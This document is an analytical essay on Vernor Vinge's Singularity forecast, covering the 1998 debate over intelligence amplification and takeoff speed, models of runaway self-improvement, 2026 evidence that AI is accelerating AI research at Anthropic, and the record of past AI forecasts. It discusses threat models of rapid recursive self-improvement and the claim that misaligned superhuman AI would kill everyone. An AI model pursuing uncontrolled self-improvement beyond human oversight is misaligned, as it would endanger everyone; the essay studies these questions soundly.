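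Yudkowsky (1998), in *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, agreed that Vinge's idea was too abstract to test without a specific model. He divided the debate into six subjects: progress in computing, how a self-improving AI would develop, the technology produced by enhanced minds, methods of enhancing brains, how enhancement would affect thinking, and how society would respond. The list is also useful to a sceptic because it separates problems that could stop work on every route, such as social upheaval, from problems such as a failure to enhance brains, which would not affect AI research.

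### Vinge's ranking

Vinge's September 1998 ranking suggests that he did not think the routes were independent. He put first a very hard takeoff, and second the possibility that no Singularity happens because people fail to manage complexity. IA tied for third with "Metaman", the gentle merging of people and machines.

Bad software can prevent a Singularity altogether only if IA and biology also fail. Vinge must have thought it quite likely that unmanageable complexity would stop them too, or at least that they would not succeed without better software. He gave no probabilities, but the second most likely outcome can't have more than a 50 per cent chance. The outcomes he named did not include biology.

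In 1993 Vinge had called IA the easier road, but he now agreed that it might develop slowly. He thought its effects might be explosive once it succeeded, and that it might come from research the public had not thought relevant.

The name "Metaman" comes from a 1993 book by Gregory Stock. Vinge recalled that an audience member at a 1982 AI conference thought this merging had happened centuries ago. Damien Sullivan took much the same view in the posts by Finney and colleagues. Companies and markets already produce things no single person fully understands, such as a Boeing 747. He thought direct links between brains might make such organizations far more efficient but would not change the kind of process involved.

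If Sullivan is right, this is the surest route, because people have been following it since they invented writing and money. But in thousands of years it has not produced a mind that clearly exceeds the best human ones. Counting it as a route to the Singularity raises the chance of success mainly by lowering the standard for success.

### Should people be amplified first?

A slower route might still be better if it is safer. In 1993, Vinge hoped IA would be safer because people could take part in the transition themselves, but he ended up much less sure. He worried about a "sinister elite" and the violence in humanity's evolutionary past, and he thought that even a network that woke up together with all of humanity could be a nightmare. He concluded only that IA deserved consideration and might give people more options.

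The case that IA would be slower than AI is strong. In a message of 12 September 1998, Yudkowsky described IA as a two-stage cycle in which technology improves minds and those minds then have to improve the technology. The surgical methods he had written about needed years of preparation and had to begin in infancy to be really effective. He therefore expected AI to arrive first. A year later, Leitl objected to genetic enhancement on similar grounds, because each further improvement would take another two decades.

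Yudkowsky has kept this view. He and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. In *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, part of the book's online supplement, they call human augmentation "much more constrained than AI". They compare augmented people to cyborg horses built with the technology of 1908 to compete with the Model T. The comparison doesn't prove anything, but there is a good reason for it, because a developer can copy a program, change the copy and delete it if the change was a mistake, which nobody can do with a person.

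They nevertheless want to enhance people for the sake of safety. They believe superhuman AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, because nobody knows how to give it suitable goals. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, they propose enhancing some researchers enough to solve this "alignment problem". They don't trust AI to solve it, since any AI capable of doing so would also be dangerous, and people couldn't check its answers. They argue that enhanced people would come "pre-aligned", with much the same brains and emotions as everyone else.

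Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind enhanced researchers one or two steps beyond Einstein or von Neumann. Researchers can be wrong without being able to tell, as the alchemists were when they thought they were learning to make gold. Scientists normally discover such mistakes when something fails, but a failure with superhuman AI might leave nobody to learn from it. Einstein worked out general relativity from very little evidence, and Yudkowsky and Soares hope that enhanced researchers would be even better at knowing when an idea was wrong.

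This hope seems to be the weakest part of the proposal. Isaac Newton, one of the cleverest people who ever lived, spent years on alchemy. A genetic score that predicts test results doesn't necessarily predict whether someone will recognize their own mistakes. The claim that enhanced people would be "pre-aligned" is more convincing for small improvements than for large ones, and being pre-aligned would guarantee no more goodwill than people have now. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a power grab is a reasonable worry. They would choose visibly altruistic people, enhance them slowly, and put them in a well-designed institution.

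The proposal has other supporters. In *New cause area*, TsviBT (2026) argued that charities should put more money into amplifying intelligence, especially through technology that lets parents choose their future children's genes. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* sets the goal of producing many people seven standard deviations above average, a level that about one person in a trillion would reach if intelligence followed a bell curve. Only about a hundred billion people have ever lived, so anyone at that level would probably be more intelligent than all of them. The goal is 105 IQ points above average, more than five times the largest gain from choosing among embryos in the earlier table.

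More clever people could also increase the danger, because some of them would work on AI. *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025) concludes that amplification would reduce the risk of human extinction despite this objection, while *HIA and X-risk part 2* collects reasons it might increase that risk. According to the forum post *Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence*, any silicon that could add substantially to a person's thinking through a brain implant could probably also serve as a superhuman AI by itself. If so, developing such implants would produce the technology their supporters want to keep people from building.

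There are also moral objections to proposals of this sort, which Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* describes as a form of eugenics. The governments that practised eugenics in the twentieth century sterilized people by force, whereas supporters of genetic enhancement want to leave the choice to parents. That difference is important, but it doesn't answer every concern. Parents who couldn't afford the procedure wouldn't have that choice, and if others used it to have much cleverer children, those who could afford it might feel they had to use it too.

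The plan's greatest practical weakness is the time it needs. Yudkowsky and Soares say enhancement can't run alongside AI development, because even researchers far beyond Einstein's level probably couldn't solve the alignment problem during an arms race. They want governments to shut down the leading AI companies first, then give enhanced researchers years or decades to work. Vinge thought no such ban would hold. If he was right, IA could come too late to matter, even if it is the safer route.

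## Would human-level machines soon become superhuman ones?

Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to first stop AI development because they expect machines to surpass people soon after matching them. Vinge expected the same in 1993. The prediction is that a machine will go from human level to clearly above it, and that the world will then change at roughly the speed of the machine's thinking. More doubted both parts in his 1998 commentary.

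### More's "Surge"

Max More pointed out that the world is already full of human-level minds, and that the cognitive scientists among them have not made anyone more intelligent. He saw no reason why artificial minds of the same quality should do better. They would think faster, but people can make up for slowness by dividing a problem among many researchers. He thought that without better ideas about intelligence, speed would make little difference and big improvements might take years, decades or even centuries.

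The comparison with cognitive scientists is weaker than it looks, because they can't experiment on brains as freely as programmers can on programs. Dividing up the work also has limits. Brooks observed that adding programmers to a late project makes it later. A hundred people can't divide up a chain of reasoning in which each step depends on the one before, so a machine that thinks a hundred times faster than a person would finish it sooner.

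More also assumed that the machine would have to make itself superhuman, but the people who got it to human level could keep improving it. Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, describes a sketch by Yudkowsky in which human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence rises in a straight line. People hardly notice differences between machines far below them, and the human range is narrow, so the machines seem to stand still for years and then suddenly overtake humans, even though their rate of progress hasn't changed. Sandberg also quotes Vinge's answer when asked if computers will ever be as smart as humans: "Yes, but only briefly."

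Chess programs took decades to get from beating beginners to beating Kasparov, and they kept improving afterwards. Human level may be harder to surpass for a system that learns mainly from human writing, which contains no examples of thinking better than the best people's. It is less of a barrier in games and mathematics, where a program can learn by checking its own results.

More's doubts about the second part are stronger. A very fast mind would still have to run experiments and wait for the results. It would also need money and the cooperation of people and firms that work at their own pace. He noted that businesses had used computers for decades before they reorganized their work around them and productivity visibly improved. He thought a few such minds would change little. He predicted "a Surge, not a Singularity", in which millions of them working together would bring swift improvement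 without a sudden break.

Vinge partly answered this in his replies to other commentators. He told Benford that superhumans would probably soon have their own infrastructure and not depend much on everybody else's. He told Sandberg that new technology would be so superior and so easy to install that even people with huge investments in the old kind would have to switch. His reply to Sandberg is a fair description of how software spreads, but it fits power stations and hospitals much less well.

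### Hanson's harder problems

Hanson questioned whether self-improvement would make intelligence grow ever faster, because he expected people to make the easy improvements first. Some people, he wrote, imagine an engineer who redesigns herself to be 1 per cent cleverer, uses the extra intelligence to do it again slightly faster, and repeats this until her intelligence becomes infinite. That requires each improvement to be as easy as the last. Schools teach the most valuable ideas early, so the benefit of more schooling eventually falls off. Factory workers improve more slowly the longer they do a job. Average IQ scores rose a great deal over the twentieth century, but at a steady rate. Computers had been making engineers more capable for decades without speeding up Moore's Law, because design problems kept getting harder.

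Hanson also distinguished a richer economy from a faster-growing one. If clever machines make some kinds of work cheaper, output jumps once. If an economy grows by 3 per cent a year and the machines add 50 per cent to its output, it gains about 14 years' growth and then goes back to growing by 3 per cent. He accepted that growth may quicken as the world economy gets bigger, but this had been happening for thousands of years, so it gave no reason to expect anything faster than the historical trend.

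This second argument works better for production than for research. Doubling a factory's speed doubles the number of cars it makes each year, with no further gain. But a laboratory that runs twice as fast keeps making discoveries at twice the rate for as long as they get no harder. So the argument about one-time gains depends on the argument about harder problems.

### Replies on the mailing list

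Vinge's main reply was that machines could run simulations much faster than brains do, as he had argued in 1993. Fast simulation addresses More's point about waiting for experiments, but only where somebody already knows the rules well enough to simulate them. Chip designers can test a circuit in simulation before anyone makes it, but nobody can simulate a human body well enough to skip a drug trial. AI research falls in between. Its experiments are themselves computations, but the only reliable way to find out what a large network will do is to train it, or to train smaller ones and extrapolate.

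Hanson gave two historical reasons to doubt any simple link between processor speed and the speed of progress. Progress sped up enormously over the past hundred thousand years, though brains ran at the same speed. In the twentieth century, computers became enormously faster, but economic growth hardly changed.

Hal Finney, a programmer on the list, replied that there was presumably a threshold, and that computers might still be too weak to make a noticeable contribution. He suggested comparing the world's total computing power with its total brainpower. To use invented numbers, if computers do a thousandth as much thinking as people, making them a hundred times more powerful raises total thinking by about a tenth. The next hundredfold increase multiplies the total by ten. A threshold explains the uneventful twentieth century quite well, but it also makes the theory difficult to test until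 the change has begun.

Hanson answered that even if total computing power was what mattered, it might double every two years, and he wasn't sure this was fast enough for Vinge's scenario. It is too slow for a transformation in a day or two, but an economy that doubled every two years would grow by 41 per cent a year, which most people would consider fast. Finney also expected "social shear", with ideas leaving the laboratories faster than society could absorb them. Hanson said this had long been true.

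Yudkowsky's argument, also among the posts by Finney and colleagues, was that computers able to do research would speed up their own improvement. In an essay that Hanson quoted, human researchers double the speed of computers every two years until the computers become researchers themselves. The next doubling also takes two years, but the computers then think twice as fast, so the one after that takes a year. Later doublings take six months, then three, and so on, so the computers' speed becomes infinite four years after they start doing the research.

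Hanson asked whose thinking was supposed to set the pace of hardware progress. If it was everyone's, computers should have been improving three times as fast, since the world's population had tripled since 1930, but they were not. If it was hardware developers', the doubling time should have shrunk to match the large increase in their numbers, and it had not. He doubted that hiring twice as many developers next year would halve it. Damien Sullivan added that engineers already used each generation of chips to design the next. He expected this feedback loop to continue, but saw no reason for it to be "explosive, as opposed to exponential".

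Yudkowsky conceded that his story was only an illustration, not a plausible situation. He was arguing that once technology improves intelligence, the rate of progress depends on the progress already made, and that this kind of feedback tends to run to extremes. He was thinking particularly of software. A program that makes its own code more efficient can immediately use the computing power it frees to look for further improvements, whereas a better chip design has to be manufactured first. He thought the Singularity would follow within a year of the first machine with superhuman technological ability, and perhaps within an hour.

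Vinge contributed little to this exchange. Hanson gave up on getting him to defend his timing and compared him to the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler, who had also expressed dramatic opinions in private about how fast change would come but, as far as Hanson knew, had not defended them in public.

### When does feedback run away?

A simple model shows what Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about. Suppose machines do research twice as fast each time their capability doubles, but each doubling takes *f* times as much work as the last. Each doubling then takes *f*/2 times as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, the times are as follows.

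| Doublings completed | Years if *f* = 1.5 | Years if *f* = 2 | Years if *f* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2.3 | 3 | 4.8 |
| 5 | 3.1 | 5 | 13.2 |
| 10 | 3.8 | 10 | 113 |

If *f* is 1.5, each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the last, and any number of doublings fits within four years. If *f* is 2, the work gets harder exactly as fast as the machines get better, so the pace stays constant, as Sullivan expected. If *f* is 3, each doubling takes 50% longer than the last. In Yudkowsky's story, *f* is 1, so the work never gets harder.

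Growing difficulty can therefore prevent a runaway, as Hanson argued, but only if it grows fast enough. If each doubling takes 50 per cent more work than the last, the runaway still happens.

Economists write the same idea as an equation,

*X*′ = *gX*^φ,

where *X* is the level of knowledge, *X*′ is how fast it grows, and *g* is a constant. If φ is greater than 1, knowledge becomes infinite at a definite date. If φ equals 1, it grows exponentially, and if φ is less than 1, its percentage growth slows down. In terms of the table, φ = 2 − log₂ *f*, so an *f* of 1.5 corresponds to a φ of about 1.4 and an *f* of 3 to about 0.4.

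Sandberg notes that economists often choose equations that exclude the first case, since infinite knowledge is absurd. He thinks this is a mistake, because an equation can describe growth accurately for a while and stop applying before anything becomes infinite. He also describes a model in which knowledge and capital can produce runaway growth together, though neither could alone. This is relevant to AI because better programs earn money that buys more computers.

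A small difference in *f* has a large effect in the long run but is hard to detect early on. If *f* is 1.9, all the doublings fit into twenty years. If it is 2.1, each doubling takes longer than the last, forever. Yet the first three doublings would take about 2.9 years in one case and 3.2 in the other, which is too close to tell apart with real data.

Hanson had asked whether anyone had figures on how many people it took to keep Moore's Law going. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues supplied them in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). Doubling the number of components on a chip took about 18 times as much research effort by the 2010s as it had in the early 1970s. Over some twenty doublings, that means each took about 15 per cent more effort than the one before.

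An increase of 15 per cent is well below the 100 per cent that would hold the pace constant, so it alone would not have prevented a runaway. None occurred because doubling the number of components on a chip did not make chip designers anything close to twice as fast. Bloom and colleagues counted only people's effort, not the help they got from computers, so the problems must have become more than 15 per cent harder. Still, their figures suggest that a sceptic about AI should ask how much a more capable machine speeds up research, as well as how much harder the research gets.

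### Work that nobody can hurry

More's point about experiments fits into the model too. Suppose a fifth of research time can't be shortened because it is spent waiting for a chemical reaction, a training run or a committee's decision. If machines do everything else ten times as fast, research as a whole goes 3.6 times as fast. If they do it a hundred times as fast, research goes 4.8 times as fast, and no increase in machine speed can push that figure above five. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law.

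If a fifth of the research can't be sped up, the runaway in the table also becomes a slowdown. With *f* at 1.5, the first three doublings take only slightly longer, 2.8 years instead of 2.3. But as research approaches its limit of five times the original speed, each doubling still requires more work than the last, so the doublings take longer and longer. Ten of them take almost 26 years instead of less than four.

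This is a strong argument against a transition within days, but the share of the work that can't be sped up could shrink. A better researcher learns more from each experiment and skips the pointless ones, and a rich company can run a thousand experiments at once. The remaining delay comes from steps that have to happen one after another. In AI research this delay may be fairly short, since most experiments are computations and a company can buy more computers, although not overnight.

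### How much AI speeds up AI research

By 2026 AI companies were using their models to help build the next ones, so the question was no longer only hypothetical. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reported on an index that Anthropic had published in September. Anthropic put the share of this work that Claude led at below 1 per cent in February and 26 per cent in August, but it used its own models to rate the work.

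If Claude did its 26 per cent of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go only about 35 per cent faster. Anthropic had already run into this problem. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude was producing so much code that human reviewers had become the bottleneck, which the company called a textbook example of Amdahl's law. In 1998 Vinge had suggested that the best research groups would no longer be short of scientists and engineers, and that this would be a sign that the Singularity was under way. Anthropic was still waiting for human reviewers, so it had not reached that point.

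Whether progress itself has sped up matters more for the runaway. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this. The company must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, and AI must plausibly be the cause. In August Anthropic said that its models had not reached this threshold. The estimates then rose quickly. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi cites a speed-up of at least 1.5 times from Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, and about 1.7 times from the documentation for a later Haiku model.

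The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its researchers spent eleven weeks with the company's internal data and interviewed its staff. They used an index that combines many test scores, and included models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that scores had been rising since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that the pace of progress had roughly doubled, though the true multiple could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.

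METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI* that the researchers also considered hiring, new data and a research breakthrough. Any of these might have started the acceleration, but none could explain why it had lasted. The researchers attributed about 80 per cent of it to AI. People were still in charge and mostly used the models as assistants.

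Readers have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential material, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, accepted that this made the work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up might give other developers "a roadmap". His reason is plausible, though it also suits the company commercially. The 80 per cent figure is therefore much less well supported than the 1.9, which at least comes from test scores.

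Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* mentions two problems with the 1.9 figure that METR itself raised. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate how much the models have improved, and progress may have been unusually slow in the years METR used for comparison.

Even so, the finding is more than the sceptics' arguments in 1998 suggested. It also surprised people who took the possibility seriously. According to thezvi, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

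Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures. In informal polls, those using its best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. There is good reason to doubt this, because METR (2026), in a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, had concluded that the company's staff survey was weak evidence, given its small sample, its framing and the difficulty people have in judging such things. But if the employees are right that their work goes 12 times as fast, and progress only doubles, about 45 per cent of the process must be going no faster than before. That part likely includes waiting for computers to finish experiments, which would support More.

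METR found no significant bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. This is weaker evidence for a runaway than it seems, because a bottleneck of this kind is hard to notice at first. If a fifth of the time is fixed, doubling the overall pace requires the rest of the work to go 2.7 times as fast, and doubling it again requires the rest to go 16 times as fast as it did originally. A company that has doubled its pace once may not realize how much harder the second doubling will be.

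On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the company based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on its observations of current ones. A day earlier, Anthropic had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its assessment, thinks Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. According to her article's subtitle, if the acceleration compounds, "the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year".

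Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether such a speedup compounds, and a single doubling of the pace can't settle that. METR compared one rate before October 2025 with another after it. In a runaway, the second rate would keep rising, whereas a single large improvement in the tools would raise it only once. Computing power was also still growing, though no faster than before, because Anthropic kept adding computers, which had helped sustain the earlier pace too. A self-feeding loop would have to keep accelerating without added computers, and nobody has tested whether it does.

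More's other obstacle, the pace of institutions, may be partly a matter of choice. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had put off training its next model by at least six weeks. The company will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model in research meant to make later models more capable, and it wants Congress to require every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's last three internal models finished training only a month or two apart, so even 14 days is a noticeable delay. If the longer wait applied to each new generation, no company could produce more than about six generations a year, however fast its machines could think. But Anthropic exempts safety research and decides for itself what qualifies, and Tech Trenches complains that nobody outside the company can check whether it keeps to the schedule.

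## Has the forecast come true, and how have similar forecasts fared?

A compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days for each new model would take up some of the time left in Vinge's range, which ends in 2030. Vinge named calendar years because Charles Platt had remarked that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like his for thirty years. Naming years made his forecast easier to check, but it was no reason to expect the forecast to be more accurate than the earlier ones.

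### Early forecasts of human-level machines

AI forecasts do have a bad record, although some of the most quoted examples are doubtful. In *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, Muehlhauser (2016) traced many of these examples to the original texts. The table lists some with fairly clear dates.

| Year | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Herbert Simon | A computer will be world chess champion within ten years | Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997 |
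| 1960 | Herbert Simon | Machines will be capable of any work a man can do within twenty years | Nothing close by 1980 |
| 1962 | I. J. Good | A machine as clever as Newton, and an explosion of science, in about 1978 | Nothing close |
| 1967 | Marvin Minsky | People will have largely solved the problem of AI within a generation | Not by the 1990s |
| 1970 | I. J. Good | An ultraintelligent machine in about 1994, give or take ten years | Not by 2004 |

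People usually date the second forecast by Simon, an economist and AI pioneer, to 1965, when he reprinted it in a book. That moves the deadline to 1985 but doesn't change the outcome. In the original passage, he was discussing what machines could technically do. He expected people to keep an economic advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment or serving customers face to face, so Muehlhauser doubts that he meant a machine with the full range of human abilities. The forecast is still wrong as written, because no machine in 1980 could do a receptionist's job at any price.

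Minsky's best-known forecast is poor evidence, because he may never have made it. In the *Life* magazine article *Shaky, the first electronic person*, Darrach (1970) quoted him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, or by 1978 at the latest. The machine would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. Other researchers told Darrach that fifteen years was more likely. Minsky denied the quotation and wrote a long rebuttal. Darrach also misspelled the name of the robot Shakey, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and thought Shakey could explore the moon for months, although according to one historian it could barely get down a straight corridor. What Minsky himself wrote in 1967 is better evidence for sceptics.

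Good's predictions fit Platt's complaint best. In 1959 he guessed that a useful artificial brain would take about 20 years. In 1970, after eleven more years of research, he estimated that the ultraintelligent machine was 24 years away.

Researchers as a group were less hopeful than these quotations suggest. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists in or near the field, about 27 per cent said machines would reach the level of an adult human within 20 years, 32 per cent said it would take 20 to 50 years, and the largest group, 42 per cent, correctly said it would take more than 50. AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism* concludes that researchers did not simply predict "twenty years" every year after the Dartmouth conference of 1956, where the field got its name. The people who make public predictions also tend to be the optimists, so a collection of quotations will exaggerate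 how wrong the field was.

### Is AI always twenty years away?

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, checked the old joke against data. Their colleagues had collected 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for a machine with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year. He used the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range, and the year assigned a 50 per cent chance if there was one. He did not adjust dates forecast for machines slightly above or below human level.

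Thirty-four of the 95 dates fell 16 to 25 years after the prediction, so the joke holds for about a third of them. Armstrong's rule converts Vinge's range of 2005 to 2030 into a single date, 2017, which is 24 years after 1993 and makes his forecast typical. But the rule discards a lot of information, because Vinge's range extends to 2030 and the passing of 2017 didn't contradict it.

They also tested the jibe that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. Only 12 of the 55 dates they could check fell within five years of the end of the forecaster's expected life, which gives the jibe little support.

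Armstrong and Sotala found that experts and non-experts predicted similar waits for AI, and that failed predictions had given similar waits too. Their most quoted finding, that experts did no better than anyone else, refers to this similarity. They did not measure accuracy, because only 15 of the predicted dates had passed and all 15 predictions were wrong.

Even the comparison of experts with non-experts came from a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data did not record who was an expert. One column recorded how each forecaster had reached a date, and 62 entries were labeled "expert authority", the same as the number of supposed experts. Kurzweil, Moravec and Good appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the mistake. Two years before the correction, Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014),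 in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, had again called expert judgment about AI dates unreliable. That may well be right, but it needs evidence other than this comparison.

Armstrong later sorted the predictions by the forecasters' fields, and AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* gives his figures. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with a human range of abilities.

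| Forecasters | Dates 10 to 25 years ahead | Dates over 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

AGI researchers chose dates 10 to 25 years ahead twice as often as other AI researchers. They may have known more, but it is at least as likely that people go into AGI research because they already expect it to succeed soon. Each group was small, and the forecasters were not a broad sample. Muehlhauser found that about 70 per cent of them were early AI scientists, members of a close-knit circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, or people whom one interviewer had questioned in 2011 and 2012. When friends who read one another's work give similar dates, those dates are not independent evidence.

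### What failed forecasts can show

The failures are not independent either. Since human-level AI had not arrived by 2012, every earlier date had to be wrong, however good or bad the reasoning behind it. The fifteen failures are therefore closer to one piece of evidence than to fifteen. They show that the forecasters were overconfident, but they reveal very little about how much longer human-level AI will take. Someone who predicts each year that it won't arrive that year will also be right every year until it does.

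Simon's chess forecast is a useful example because the event did happen, after forty years instead of ten. By 1990 he had missed his deadline by 23 years, but nobody could have inferred from this that Deep Blue's victory was seven years away.

A more useful test of a new forecast is whether the forecaster reasons the way the old ones did. Armstrong and Sotala distinguished progress by "grind", meaning a lot of familiar work, from progress that needs new ideas. People can predict grind fairly well. Chip makers did so for decades, whereas mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will prove a famous conjecture. A forecaster who argues from computing power to AI is treating the whole problem as grind, which is justified only if he can show that it needs no new ideas. Vinge had not shown this. He expected false starts with the software but had no way to estimate how long they would last.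 The sceptics of 1993 were therefore right to distrust his date, even if it turns out to be correct.

Sceptics have also misjudged what was coming. In June 2008 the engineers' magazine *IEEE Spectrum* published *The Singularity*, a special report with contributions from Zorpette and Horgan (2008), among others. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter doubted that a singularity would happen in the next couple of centuries, but in a 2023 interview he said that recent AI systems had shaken his beliefs about this. The neuroscientists Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi suggested testing a machine for consciousness by asking it to describe a picture concisely, and said that no program came close to doing so. Phones now do this routinely, though few people would call them conscious.

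Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (not Fred Brooks of OS/360), gave a more useful sceptical answer because he listed what machines lacked: a two-year-old's ability to recognize objects, a four-year-old's language, a six-year-old's dexterity and an eight-year-old's social understanding. He thought achieving these might take 10 years or 100, and strongly suspected that truly intelligent machines would not arrive before 2030. Machines now have far more than a four-year-old's command of language and can probably recognize objects as well as a two-year-old. Dexterity looks like the hardest item left on his list, but it matters less for Vinge's forecast because a machine could be a superhuman physicist without it.

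Nobody has a good measure of how accurate either side's predictions have been. Holden Karnofsky looked for one, and his main finding, published on his blog Cold Takes, was that the record of past futurists is hard to judge.

### Scoring Vinge's dates

Unlike Good, who moved his dates later as they approached, Vinge kept his. In a March 2008 interview, he said that progress since 1993 had gone along "without too many great surprises". The interviewer published the conversation after Vinge's death in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (Orban 2024). In *IEEE Spectrum* a few months after the interview, Vinge stood by 2030, assuming that no catastrophe intervened. He again cited the growth of computing and the number of possible routes to superhuman intelligence, but allowed that a serious mistake about the nature of thought could still prevent it.

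However, in a conference talk, Vinge (2005) called the Singularity "not at all a sure thing", though he considered it the most likely future without a catastrophe. Vinge (2010), in *The Technological Singularity*, gave the same opinion and dates to an audience of AI researchers, after friends had asked him whether things were on schedule.

A rough calculation shows that keeping the dates was reasonable. Vinge never said how surprised he would be if the Singularity came before 2005, or after 2030 or never. If he gave each of those a 10 per cent chance and spread the other 80 per cent evenly over the years between, then by the middle of 2008, with no Singularity yet, he should still have given about an 87 per cent chance to its happening by the end of 2030. By the end of 2026, the same reasoning gives only 55 per cent. This leaves out everything anyone has learned about AI since 1993, but it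 shows that the probability of an unfulfilled forecast coming true can fall very little for fifteen years and then a great deal in the last few.

His individual statements have done differently.

Vinge's forecast that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist by 2023 was wrong on any ordinary reading. The thirty years ran out in March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4. GPT-4 was far from superhuman at most kinds of thinking, and nobody knew how to build something that was. Vinge's defenders could say that the means already existed if a superhuman system eventually turns out to be a similar network with more computing power and better training, but that would let them declare the forecast correct many years after its deadline. Vinge was right about part of the means, since the largest computers had by then passed most estimates of the brain's computing power.

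Vinge also wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He was right that it would not arrive before 2005, and he deserves some credit for that, because Good's last date in the table was too early. Whether it will arrive by 2030 is still open. A superhuman machine built in December 2030 would fall within Vinge's range, but it would come more than seven years after the date by which he predicted, in his opening sentence, that the means to create one would exist.

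Vinge also forecast that the human era would end shortly after superhuman intelligence was created. This hasn't been tested, because superhuman intelligence would have to exist first. If the forecast meant the years just after 2023, it has failed so far, because people still run governments and companies, including AI companies.

Vinge had also listed signs that would show the Singularity was not coming. His 2005 list included hardware levelling off, software projects failing, and weak demand for hardware. Hardware did not level off, and demand for it has been enormous, but large software projects do still fail. His signs of success included the automation of higher and higher levels of work, which has happened in programming. These signs suggest he was right about the direction of events, but they don't show whether he was right about 2030.

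### Where systems stood at the end of 2026

METR estimates the length of the tasks an AI model can complete, measured by how long they take skilled people. Its researchers time people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and test the model on the same tasks. They then calculate the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

| Model | Date | Task length at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
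| GPT-4 | Released March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-5 | Released August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Released February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Tested March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The first two figures come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026. In March, a correction lowered the results for recent models by up to a fifth. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the last figure is a lower limit, and the method can't measure how much better later models are.

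Several groups, including the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic, have estimated that the length of tasks AI models can complete at a 50% success rate doubles about every four months. A working year is about 2,000 hours, or seven doublings from 16 hours. Models would reach that length in the middle of 2028 if each doubling took four months, or in the spring of 2030 if each took seven, roughly the average pace from 2019 to 2025. Both dates are within Vinge's range. But the calculation assumes that the trend will continue at task lengths METR cannot yet measure, and a machine that fails at half of its year-long tasks would not necessarily be superhuman.

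AI has improved even faster at mathematics. FrontierMath is a set of difficult problems from the research institute Epoch AI, and Tier 4 contains the hardest. When Epoch launched this tier in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best model solved about 5 per cent. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* reports that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent and then solved the one problem no AI had solved before. Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning it could no longer distinguish the best models.

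The two scores come from different versions of the problem set. Epoch found errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems and published a corrected set in June 2026, with 43 problems in Tier 4. The corrections can explain only a little of the rise. Even if 42 per cent of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to answer correctly, excluding them would have raised the first score only from 5 per cent to about 9.

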